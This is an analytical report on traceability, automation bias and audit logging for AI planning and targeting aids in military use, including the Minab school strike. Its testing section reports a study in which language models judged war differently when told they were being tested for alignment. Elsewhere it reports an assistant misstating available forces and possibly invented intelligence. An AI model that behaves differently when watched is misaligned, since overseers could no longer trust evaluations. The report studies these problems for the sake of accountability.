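The closest test of a language-model planner with human users is a British study, *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025). It connected three OpenAI models to a military simulation made by CAE, the company where most of the researchers work. The user guarded a fictional secure site with a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. One model wrote an overall plan at the start, another used the plan to suggest a next step whenever something happened, and the third answered typed questions.

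Ten CAE employees took part, none with military experience. Each did four sessions, with and without the assistant, facing either five threats one after another or fourteen that could overlap. In the fourteen-threat sessions, they investigated 83.6% of the threats unaided and 67.1% with the assistant, and resolved about 42% unaided and 41% with it. In the five-threat sessions, the assistant made no significant difference.

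Eye-tracking suggests this happened because participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text window and about a quarter less time watching the simulation. On average, they asked it about one substantive question per session, although it gave its reasoning only on request. Their trust in it fell from 70.0 to 52.5 on the questionnaire's scale when the sessions got busy. The researchers found most of its suggestions credible, but it placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where there is water, and told one user that extra armed units were available when there were none.

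A test of ten novices on a simple task cannot show how a trained staff would perform. Price and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy for advice to help, and attribute some of the distraction to the dense text and poorly integrated window. The result still suggests that people under pressure may leave the second layer of a display closed, so anything the commander must not miss has to be on the first screen.

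### Who follows wrong advice

The best evidence on automation bias among future officers comes from the study by Kahn and colleagues. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, looked at pictures of aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and classified each as friendly or enemy. They then saw advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which ran an identical experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries.

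On the easier pictures, where a careful look could give the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Only about half of the trials contained wrong advice. In a model limited to those trials and adjusted for practice scores, AI background, age and sex, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

The cadets did not seem more willing than the civilians to accept good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected a correct AI answer in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, but these figures are probably too high. The AI gave correct advice in only about half of the trials, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct answers. They had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so many of them presumably already had the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only advice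 that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals look too large for that.

They credit military education and AI training for the difference but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Other causes are possible. The civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and scored only 52% in practice. The cadets were volunteers, and none had commanded in a war. No one in either group saw an explanation, so the study doesn't show whether a trace would have helped.

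In one survey, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was "still undergoing testing", although the advice was no more accurate. A badge reading "validated" could have the same effect, so the screen should show a measured error rate and the test conditions.

*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports that students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College were more willing to consult a language model when working outside their own speciality. An artillery officer, for example, used it more readily when an exercise made him a logistics planner. This is reasonable, but it means that the people who rely on the software most are often the least able to spot its mistakes. The evidence is self-reported and comes from one school.

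### Explanations that persuade

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the usual remedies for over-reliance into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that show them how certain the system is. Many designers hope explanations will also help people reject wrong advice. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether they do, using civilians.

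The first, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), asked 240 people with some experience of used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. An AI system that was right 75% of the time advised them. Some participants saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. Half of each group also got written explanations.

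In the second, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates science and maths problems that most could not solve, along with AI answers that were wrong half the time. Each group of 25 saw a different kind of explanation.

| Experiment | What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
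| Used cars | Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 58.1% |
| Used cars | Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 64.2% |
| Used cars | No written explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% |
| Used cars | Written explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% |
| Science problems | Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Science problems | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Science problems | The model's full working | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Science problems | Summary of the working | 66.0% | 51.0% |
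| Science problems | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

With the cars, more information mostly made people agree with the AI more. The written explanations did lead to more correct decisions overall, but largely because the AI's advice was usually right. Participants were correct in 61.8% of cases when they saw only the AI's answer and 66.9% when they saw all the information, and they would have done better by accepting the AI's answer every time.

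The separate verdicts had an effect only when they agreed; seeing them conflict did not change what participants decided. Participants treated agreement as confirmation, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to accuracy. This habit makes some sense in real use, where agreement between independent sources does carry some information. It becomes dangerous when a drone image and a brigade summary agree because the summary repeats the image. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they disagree, stating what the disagreement means for reliability, and explaining the conflict itself. They did not test these suggestions.

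On the science problems, only the two-sided explanation both raised acceptance of right answers and clearly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. But each rate for wrong answers rests on about 100 judgements, so a gap of 7 points between two such groups could easily be chance. People rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. This is a warning against judging explanations by how much people like them. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

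None of these participants was a soldier or had a trace to open. Still, the results favour a first screen that shows the rival option and the missing evidence over one that praises Option A in a fluent paragraph. A stricter design would have the commander record a choice between the road and the helicopter before the recommendation appears. Experiments have found that this kind of forced thinking reduces over-reliance, but it takes more effort.

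### Thirty recommendations an hour

An evacuation produces one decision, but a headquarters that routes convoys, drones and supplies all day may face many more. If a full check takes 4 minutes and 30 recommendations arrive in an hour, checking them all takes 120 minutes. One reviewer can check only 15 of them in that hour.

Recommendations the reviewer cannot get to either wait or go out unchecked. If they wait, the last to arrive will spend about an hour in the queue, and an image that was 40 minutes old when the recommendation was made will be 100 minutes old by the time it is reviewed. If the reviewer speeds up to 2 minutes each, every recommendation gets half the time a full check takes.

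| Choice | Arithmetic | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | Two, if neither ever pauses; three in practice | Each assumes that another has caught the problem, and trained people are scarce |
| Fewer recommendations | The software sends only 15 | The filter drops a good option and nobody knows it existed |
| Full checks only where a rule needs judgement | 10 full checks and 20 one-minute looks fill the hour | Errors that have nothing to do with the rules get only a quick look |

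The third choice uses the verdicts from the rules check. Anything marked "undecided" or "permitted if approved" gets a full 4-minute check, and the rest get a look at the first screen. But the rules check would miss the impossible plan with four missing ambulances and the weapon that can't see through cloud, because neither breaks a rule of engagement. A clause with a mistyped distance could also lead to a verdict of "permitted", and that recommendation would then get only a look at the first screen. The reviewer should therefore also fully check some recommendations picked at random. With 8 that need judgement and 2 picked at random, the hour is exactly full, so a ninth that needs judgement means dropping one of the random checks.

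A reviewer may check a bad recommendation and still approve it. Suppose 3 of the 30 are wrong and the reviewer checks 15 at random. In the used-car experiment, people rejected roughly 40% of wrong advice. At that rate the reviewer would stop an average of 0.6 bad recommendations per hour (3 × 0.5 × 0.4) and turn down about four good ones. A second reviewer would raise the number of bad recommendations stopped to 1.2 per hour, but so would a display that doubled a single reviewer's chance of spotting an error. An officer who can open the drone image ought to accept wrong advice less often than a car buyer. But a review that Kahn and colleagues quote found that people make this error more when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, so reviewers may become less alert as the software improves.

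### Speed and the power to refuse

Armed forces buy these systems largely for speed, and the argument for speed is serious. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people using the Pentagon's Maven Smart System in one US Army corps matched the targeting work of a cell of more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days. On this view, every check gives up some of that speed, and an enemy who skips the checks will act first. Price's study gives this objection some support, because participants left more threats unexamined when they had an extra window to read.

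The opposing argument is that a commander who cannot check a recommendation has not made a decision. Several scholars warn that such systems can turn officers into passive recipients of a program's output. An officer in that position still signs off on the recommendation but has no basis for refusing it.

Whether a check is practical depends on the time available. Option A needs 150 minutes for loading, driving and unloading, against a limit of 360, so a 4-minute check uses about 2% of the slack. The programs that compare distances and count ambulances add almost no time. A 4-minute check is useless for a missile that will arrive in 3 minutes. Faster planning can also free time for checks. In the staff-college trial, 14 students needed about 5 hours for their mission analysis and the two with AI agents needed 2. The 3 hours saved would be enough for 45 full checks. This was a single trial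 scored by its own authors, who rated the AI briefing at 60% of the human one, largely because it lacked maps.

A commander can decide in advance how closely to check each kind of recommendation. They may rule that supply runs inside the base need only a one-minute look, and that anything involving an armed escort needs a full check. This is a real decision if the commander knows the software's error rate and can withdraw the permission for quick checks. It becomes harder to defend as the possible harm grows, since nobody has looked at the particular school or road affected.

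Kahn and colleagues blame the organisation rather than the operator when procedures tell people to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Staffing is one such procedure. A headquarters that gives one reviewer thirty recommendations an hour has chosen to leave half of them without a full check, so the record should name the officer who set that ratio as well as the reviewer.

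## Keeping a record that investigators can use

Suppose the commander approves Option A, gunmen attack the convoy beside a wood, and two patients die. Three months later, an investigator asks why the commander chose the north road. By then a contractor has updated the language model twice, and the commander has moved to another post. The investigator can reconstruct the recommendation only from what the software saved at the time.

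### What to store

| Item | Entry for the evacuation | What the investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The drone image, patrol report, map and weather report, as files | Look at the same picture, and at what the program ignored |
| Retrieved passages | The text the search program gave the language model, and the passages that just missed | See whether Rule 4 ever reached the model |
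| Versions | Planner, fusion program and language model; rules of engagement, version 3 | Run the same software against the same rules |
| Settings | Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and who set them; the model's instructions | Find out whose priorities decided the ranking |
| Options | A 7.6, B 6.9, C 6.8, and any option dropped before scoring | Check what the commander could have chosen |
| Edits | At 14:03 the commander lowers the chance that the road is clear from 82% to 70%, and A's total falls to 7.2 | Separate the person's judgement from the system's |
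| Screen | The five lines shown, any warnings, and which lines the commander opened | Establish what the commander knew |
| Approval | Name, rank, 14:06, and any reason given aloud | Identify the decision and its moment |

An investigator often needs more than the material that supported Option A, although saving only that would be cheaper. The patrol report had no effect on the ranking, but without a copy of it, nobody can show that ignoring it was reasonable. Investigators also need the recommendations that the commander refused. If a headquarters keeps only the approved ones, nobody can later tell whether its officers ever refused any.

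### A log that shows tampering

After two deaths, somebody may want the log to look better than it did. A hash function makes this harder to hide. It turns a file of any length into a short number, called a hash, and even a tiny change to the file almost certainly gives a different hash. In a chained log, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and from the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *m*ᵢ)

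Here *m*ᵢ is the content of entry *i* and *H* is the hash function. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose results have 64 characters. A toy version that shows the principle multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry's number, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from 1.

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:36, north road 82% likely to be clear | 82 | 7 × 1 + 82 = 89 | 89 |
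| 14:00, Option A recommended with a total of 7.6 | 76 | 7 × 89 + 76 = 699 | 20 |
| 14:06, commander approves | 1406 | 7 × 20 + 1406 = 1546 | 91 |

Now someone changes 82% to 92% so that the road looks safer. The first hash should then be 2, but the log contains 89. If the forger corrects it, the hash for 14:00 should be 90, but the log contains 20. If the forger corrects that as well, the last hash becomes 96 instead of 91.

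At that point the forged log is consistent again, so the chain gives no protection unless someone out of the forger's reach has a copy of the original 91 hashes. The headquarters could radio each new hash to brigade, which would file it. Brigade's copy would also reveal the simpler trick of deleting the last few entries, which the chain alone can't show because a shortened chain is still valid.

Hashes cannot show that an entry was false when somebody wrote it. If the duty officer logs a check of the ambulances that never took place, the chain will preserve the false entry. The toy function also has only 97 possible results, so about one forgery in 97 would go unnoticed. By contrast, nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

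### Running the model again

An investigator with the inputs, versions and settings can reproduce the weighted sum's result of 7.6 every time, but often cannot reproduce a language model's recommendation exactly.

A model writes one token at a time. It gives each candidate token a probability, and most systems then pick one at random according to those probabilities. Operators can make the system always take the most probable token, but the answers may still vary because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (4 + 1,000) − 1,000 gives 0, while 4 + (1,000 − 1,000) gives 4. A server processes many requests together, and the number of requests can change that order. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the system picks, and everything the model writes afterwards may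 differ.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question to an open model 1,000 times with the random choice switched off and got 80 different answers. They also showed that servers can be programmed to give the same answer every time, though more slowly. Most systems do not do this by default, but a military buyer could ask for it.

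The record should therefore contain the text the model produced, not only the inputs and settings used to produce it. Investigators can still learn from rerunning the model. If the logged answer recommends Option A and 16 of 20 reruns do too, the logged answer was typical. If no rerun recommends Option A, the commander may have received a rare answer, but more probably the record lacks something that influenced the model, such as an instruction that somebody later deleted.

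Reruns also depend on having the old model, which an armed force can lose if the supplier retires it or the two fall out. Bloomberg's *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* reports that Anthropic, which provided its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the department because the company thought the technology too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. An armed force that wants to rerun last year's recommendations has to secure access to last year's model in its contract with the supplier.

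### Lost connections, allies and secrets

The convoy commander's tablet may lose contact with headquarters for an hour. During that time it should keep writing its own chain, then send it when the link returns, starting with the hashes. Over a radio link of 256 kilobits per second, a 25-megabyte image takes about 13 minutes to send, while its SHA-256 hash takes a thousandth of a second. Brigade can therefore hold proof of what the image contained long before the image arrives.

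Clocks on separate devices drift apart, so times alone may put events in the wrong order. Exchanging hashes also helps with this. If an entry on the tablet includes the headquarters' latest hash, the tablet entry must have been written after the headquarters' entry. If neither log contains a hash from the other, an investigator has only the clocks to establish the order between them, and should say so.

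For each change to the rules, the record needs the time it was issued and the time the unit received it. Suppose brigade widens the Rule 4 distance around the school from 500 metres to a kilometre at 14:20, and a convoy commander's tablet receives the change at 14:50. If the convoy passed 700 metres from the school at 14:35, it broke the rule in force but obeyed the only version its commander had. If the record gave only the time of issue, the commander would look negligent.

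Allies complicate record-keeping because each keeps its own log under its own secrecy rules. If one of the two escort vehicles belongs to an ally, neither nation may be willing to hand over its log, but they can still exchange hashes along with times and verdicts. If there is an inquiry, the ally can produce the file and anyone can check that it matches the hash from that day. Someone who knows that a hidden entry reads either "clear" or "blocked" could hash both words and compare the results with the exchanged hash, so the software should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. The allies also have to agree beforehand how long each will keep its files, since a hash is useless without the file to check against it.

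A complete log is sensitive because it gathers the rules of engagement, the sources and the force's habits in one place. An enemy who stole it could work out why the system recommends one road over another. Encrypting each kind of content separately limits the damage from a theft and lets a legal investigator read the rules and approvals without seeing the intercepts. The unit under investigation should not control the only copy.

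### What the law of armed conflict requires

No treaty requires armed forces to log what their software recommends. The need for a record follows from two other duties.

Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires precautions in attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. Article 52 requires them to presume, in case of doubt, that a school or similar building is not in military use. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol, but most states treat the basic duty of precaution as custom that binds everyone. The Pentagon's law of war manual, as revised in 2023, also contains a presumption of civilian status.

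"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so courts and investigators ask what the commander knew or could have found out at the time. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas quotes Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who says investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. To answer that, they need to know what was on the screen.

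The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people suspected of grave breaches, such as wilful killing, and to bring them to trial. According to the ICRC's study of customary law, states must also investigate all war crimes that their own forces may have committed. An attack that kills civilians is not necessarily a war crime, since it may be lawful or an honest mistake. But a state can hardly tell without examining the facts, and software that discards the records makes the duty to investigate hard to fulfil.

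### American, NATO and British policy

Policy is more explicit. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, including that its systems be "traceable". This principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and of how people develop and operate it, including through auditable methods, data sources and documentation. In 2023 the department's digital and AI office published a Responsible AI Toolkit to help teams apply the principles. One of its six groups of activities is called "Log for Traceability".

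NATO's AI strategy of October 2021 includes a principle of "explainability and traceability". Under this principle, NATO's AI systems should be appropriately understandable and transparent, partly through review procedures and checks by NATO or its members. Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, lists "understanding" among its five principles and requires designers to build in ways to understand a system and its outputs. A 2024 directive, Joint Service Publication 936, sets out how defence teams must apply these five principles.

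These texts all contain "appropriate" or a similar word, so a project can satisfy them by documenting how its model was trained without storing anything about individual recommendations. The table at the start of this section sets a stricter standard than any of them.

The five kinds of link leave out policy objections. War on the Rocks describes UK targeting doctrine as having a legal adviser assess whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser assess whether to carry it out. A lawful strike may still ruin ceasefire talks or offend an ally. If the policy adviser objects, the record should also include the objection, in the adviser's own words, attached to the approval.

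### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy built around speed. It orders work on AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and sets up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute. The 2020 principles are policy rather than statute, so the board could in principle waive a duty to keep a trace that rests on them alone.

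In April the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures by which the US services decide together what to attack. The Pentagon has not published it, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy. At present a human initiates actions, but the doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It contains a warning against over-reliance on AI output and leaves the commander responsible for complying with the law of war and the rules of engagement. According to the doctrine, AI-enhanced decisions need clear ethical guidelines, but it does not supply any.

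When a person starts an action, there is a click to log, but when a person only monitors, approval may consist of doing nothing. A lack of response in the log could mean that the monitor agreed, was distracted or had a broken screen. Such a system would therefore have to store when the alert appeared, how long the monitor had to stop the action and whether the stop button worked.

A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days, ending in September at the latest, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. It isn't clear that the department met the deadline. The existing directive, from 2023, requires designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers weapons, so a planning system that only ranks routes may fall outside even a revised version. Later in June the Pentagon announced AI tools to turn intelligence into options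 for commanders more quickly, and said the tools would not select or strike targets on their own.

In September, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for the relevant inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to examine two reported AI failures. One was a missile strike on a school. In the other, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, the military aborted an interdiction after Special Operations Command Pacific circulated intelligence containing information that an AI system may have invented. Nobody has independently confirmed this. A provenance record that marked each sentence as written by a person or a model could settle the question quickly.

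### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, says that two American Tomahawks struck it. The school stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, on land that was once part of a military compound.

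Reported death tolls from the Minab school strike in Iran differ widely, especially for children. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 in April, 120 of them pupils. Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 adults, while The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) puts the total at 175 or more.

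Much of the account of what went wrong comes from unnamed officials. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises what Bloomberg learned from them. Walls and entrances separated the school from the base by about 2017, and images from the following year show painted buildings and a football field. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but not in the main targeting database, which still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Officials also blamed a rushed timetable and cuts to civilian-protection staff.

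### What is known about AI's part

The US military's main AI tool in the campaign was Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and planning strikes, which draws on more than 150 data inputs. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it replaced work people had done across eight or nine systems. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said Maven helped identify priority targets and choose the weapons.

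Accounts conflict about what Anthropic's language model, Claude, did inside Maven. The Decoder cites reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both could be true if a point of interest became a target only after a person acted on it. A trace would need to distinguish those steps.

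None of this establishes that AI picked the school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March that its sources blamed people. In May, Lyngaas wrote that it was still unclear whether AI had played any role. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not show that an AI system independently decided to attack a school.

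The targeting staff reportedly used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with other images from early 2019, seven years before the strike, which already showed a football field. The staff's images may have been older than reported, too coarse, or of a different part of the site. The accounts of warnings also conflict. If staff wrongly assumed that software would flag stale intelligence, the software presumably gave no warning. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did have alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency". The platform may not be Maven, or different offices may have seen different screens.

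The removal test helps separate the possible causes. Without the AI, a human planner using the same database to look for Revolutionary Guard sites would quite possibly have chosen the same one, because the database entry was already wrong. If the entry had been removed instead, the software would have had much less reason to suggest the site. On the reported facts, the stale entry looks like the decisive input. AI may still have mattered if its speed left people too little time to check, or if staff believed it was checking for them.

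War on the Rocks divides 24 hours by a thousand strikes and gets about 86 seconds per targeting decision. A person would have had only that long for each decision if one person made them all in sequence. Twenty officers sharing the work would have had almost 29 minutes for each, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war began. The average also doesn't show how long anybody spent on Minab, which the software may or may not have logged.

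| Question | Stored link that would answer it | What the answer would mean |
|---|---|---|
| How did the school enter the target list? | The creation record of the target, with the person or program that proposed it | If the target existed before Maven processed it, AI did not select it |
| Which picture did reviewers see? | "Rests on" link to the image file, with its date | An early image would explain an honest mistake; one with a football field would not |
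| Could any program read the 2019 note? | The list of databases searched | If none could, nobody should have expected a warning based on it |
| Did an alert appear, and who closed it? | The screen record, with names and times | A dismissed alert points to people and their deadlines, a missing one to the design |
| Did AI change the site's priority? | The ranking with and without the model's contribution | A site that moved up to the first day would give AI a causal part |
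| How long did the approver have? | Times of opening and approval | A few seconds would suggest that the approval was a formality |

The alerts also matter legally, because a school is presumed civilian when there is doubt, and a warning that the intelligence is too old to trust is a reason for doubt. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. A commander who closed the warning is in a different legal position from one who never saw it.

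If staff believed that Maven checked the age of its data, even a complete log would not show that this belief was a cause. Investigators would have to look for the belief's origin in training slides, sales presentations and interviews. The inquiry into the mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021 worked this way. According to War on the Rocks, the reviewers reconstructed what the analysts saw and assumed.

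### Where the investigation stands

The preliminary finding that the United States was responsible became public on 11 March. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to the CNN account in Egypt Independent, which cites an official who blamed the later delay on failures that went back years. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days had passed without a final accounting, although the military had evidence almost at once that the school had been hit. A UN-backed fact-finding mission then found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in another strike the same day.

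In October, The Straits Times reported that Hegseth's advisers meant to hold the report back until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Officials said the inquiry had been all but complete for several months, while the Pentagon said it was continuing. The difference matters because a House committee's bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of the inquiry's completion. That deadline would never apply if the inquiry never formally ended. In mid-November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) used the evidence available to them to assess the strike's legality in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*.

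Central Command has tightened its procedures and, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence. Palantir has built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets. These checks may well catch the next outdated entry, but people may also take the absence of a warning for a clean result, so each check should record what it compared and what it couldn't access.

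### Approval without control

Witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions testified to members of Congress on 16 September 2026 at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission is a bipartisan House body that cannot pass legislation. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the witnesses' warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The hearing also discussed the difficulty of reconstructing recommendations afterwards.

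Hegseth told senators in the spring that "humans make decisions", and a log with a name beside every strike would support that claim. But the log would look the same if officers had approved whatever the system recommended. Investigators also need to see what officers did before they approved each strike, and how often they refused.

Refusals are easy to count, and an officer's perfect approval record can be evidence against the review process. One of the Air Force's tools in the DASH-2 experiment gave valid recommendations only 70% of the time. An officer who approved 20 in a row from such a tool would have passed about six bad ones, and the chance that all 20 were good is less than one in a thousand. The refusal rate should be used only as a diagnostic, because if it becomes a target, officers will start refusing an occasional low-stakes recommendation, such as a supply run, to look attentive.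 Time on the screen is also an unreliable measure of attention, since an officer can leave a page open while taking a phone call.

### Who takes the blame

A record that names the approver may protect everyone else from blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the human operator in her examples takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

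After Minab, the Pentagon told CNN that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Palantir disclaims responsibility for the data. The analyst's note sat in the wrong system for more than six years. The records probably include a timed and signed approval of the strike, but are unlikely to include one for keeping the note there.

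Still, doing without a record would not protect the officer. Somebody usually gets blamed after a disaster, and an officer with no log cannot prove that the screen showed a military site and no warning. The convoy commander who passed 700 metres from the school avoided blame only because the tablet had stored the time the new rule arrived. The law of armed conflict also judges people on the information they had, so an accurate copy of the screen is often their best defence.

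The record's fairness depends largely on how far back it goes. It should name the people who set the weights, accepted the software with its known error rate, decided how many recommendations each reviewer would handle, and left two databases unconnected. These decisions come months or years before an attack, so an ordinary log of the day's events will miss them. Each decision can be added to the chain with a date and a name, and the approval can then link back to it.

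Fear of punishment can also leave gaps in the record, because an officer who expects prosecutors to read every remark will stop typing doubts into the system. The US armed forces face the same problem after aircraft crashes, so they run a safety investigation, in which witnesses can speak in confidence, separately from the legal one. A similar split would suit military AI, provided that confidentiality covers only what people say afterwards. The log, including its images, rankings and times, has to remain available to the investigators who decide whether anyone broke the law.

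## Testing whether the traceability works

Before a brigade relies on traces, testers have to measure how often their links are wrong. In an acceptance test, they build cases whose correct links they already know and plant errors in some of them. They then run the system, score each kind of link separately, and watch officers use the traces. A supplier's demonstration won't show the error rate, because the supplier chooses the cases.

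### Cases with known answers

The evacuation could be one such case. The testers would write the order, map, inventory, rules and reports. A planner, an analyst and a legal adviser would then list every correct link before the system processes anything, because an expert who has read a fluent answer may agree with it.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published model for this kind of test. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, the company behind Donovan. They wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve staff documents, and asked language models for a mission analysis. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail requirements, each labeled with its source and importance. The researchers fixed the requirements before grading and stored a hash of every document, so each score can be matched to a known version of the test.

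Testers can count the links a system missed only if their own list of correct links is complete. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) used models to link software projects' goals to online discussions, but could not report this count because no complete list existed. For rules of engagement, a complete list is practical. Ten actions and forty rules make 400 pairs, which a legal adviser can judge in under seven hours at a minute each. Nobody can do this for ten thousand intelligence reports, so the test packet has to be small, which makes the right report easier to find than it would be in an operation. Adding reports about other roads makes the search more realistic.

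Experts will also disagree. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when graders agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Four planners who graded a sample for MA-Bench reached 0.42. If chance would produce agreement on 60% of items, that kappa would mean they agreed on about 77%. When two legal advisers still disagree after discussing a rule, the correct answer is probably "undecided", so a system that returns "permitted" has failed.

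### Planted errors

An error in the inputs tests the system, and an error in a finished trace tests the reviewer.

| Link | Error planted in the inputs | Error planted in a finished trace |
|---|---|---|
| serves | A later order names a different hospital | The armed escort is linked to "little disruption to the town" |
| uses | Another unit already has four of the eight ambulances | The inventory check dates from yesterday |
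| rests on | The drone image shows a different road | The weather report appears as evidence for the ranking |
| permitted by | Brigade's approval expires before the convoy reaches the school | Rule 2 appears as the authority for carrying weapons |
| forbidden by | Only the map shows the school, and the request doesn't mention it | The link from Option B to Rule 4 is missing |

Most test cases should contain no planted error, or reviewers will learn to reject everything. Testers can plant only the errors they think of, so they should add every mistake that turns up in exercises, such as an infrared weapon chosen for a target under cloud.

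The testers should run each case several times, because a language model's answers vary, and score every run. They should give the model the same instructions the staff use, without mentioning a test, because mentioning one can change the answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to order a war. He varied five facts, including the probability of success and the number of civilian victims, and collected 12,800 answers. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3.

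The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without it, while civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 with it. The task was artificial, and the result doesn't show that any model was hiding something. But a removal test run under such a notice could identify a different deciding input than the one that decides the recommendation in an operation. Running cases with and without the notice would show whether a particular system is affected.

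### Scoring each kind of link

For goals, the testers count how many actions have a "serves" link and how many of those links the experts accept. If 144 of the 150 actions in the cases have a link and the experts accept 126 of those links, then 96% of the actions have a link, the figure a supplier will probably quote, but only 84% have a correct one. For resources, a separate program can recalculate every quantity and time window, which leaves little to dispute.

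Testing the system's citations of rules and evidence requires two measures. Precision is the share of cited items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the system cited. If 12 rules apply to an option and the system cites 9, of which 8 apply, precision is 8/9 (89%) and recall is 8/12 (67%).

precision = 8 / 9 = 0.89

recall = 8 / 12 = 0.67

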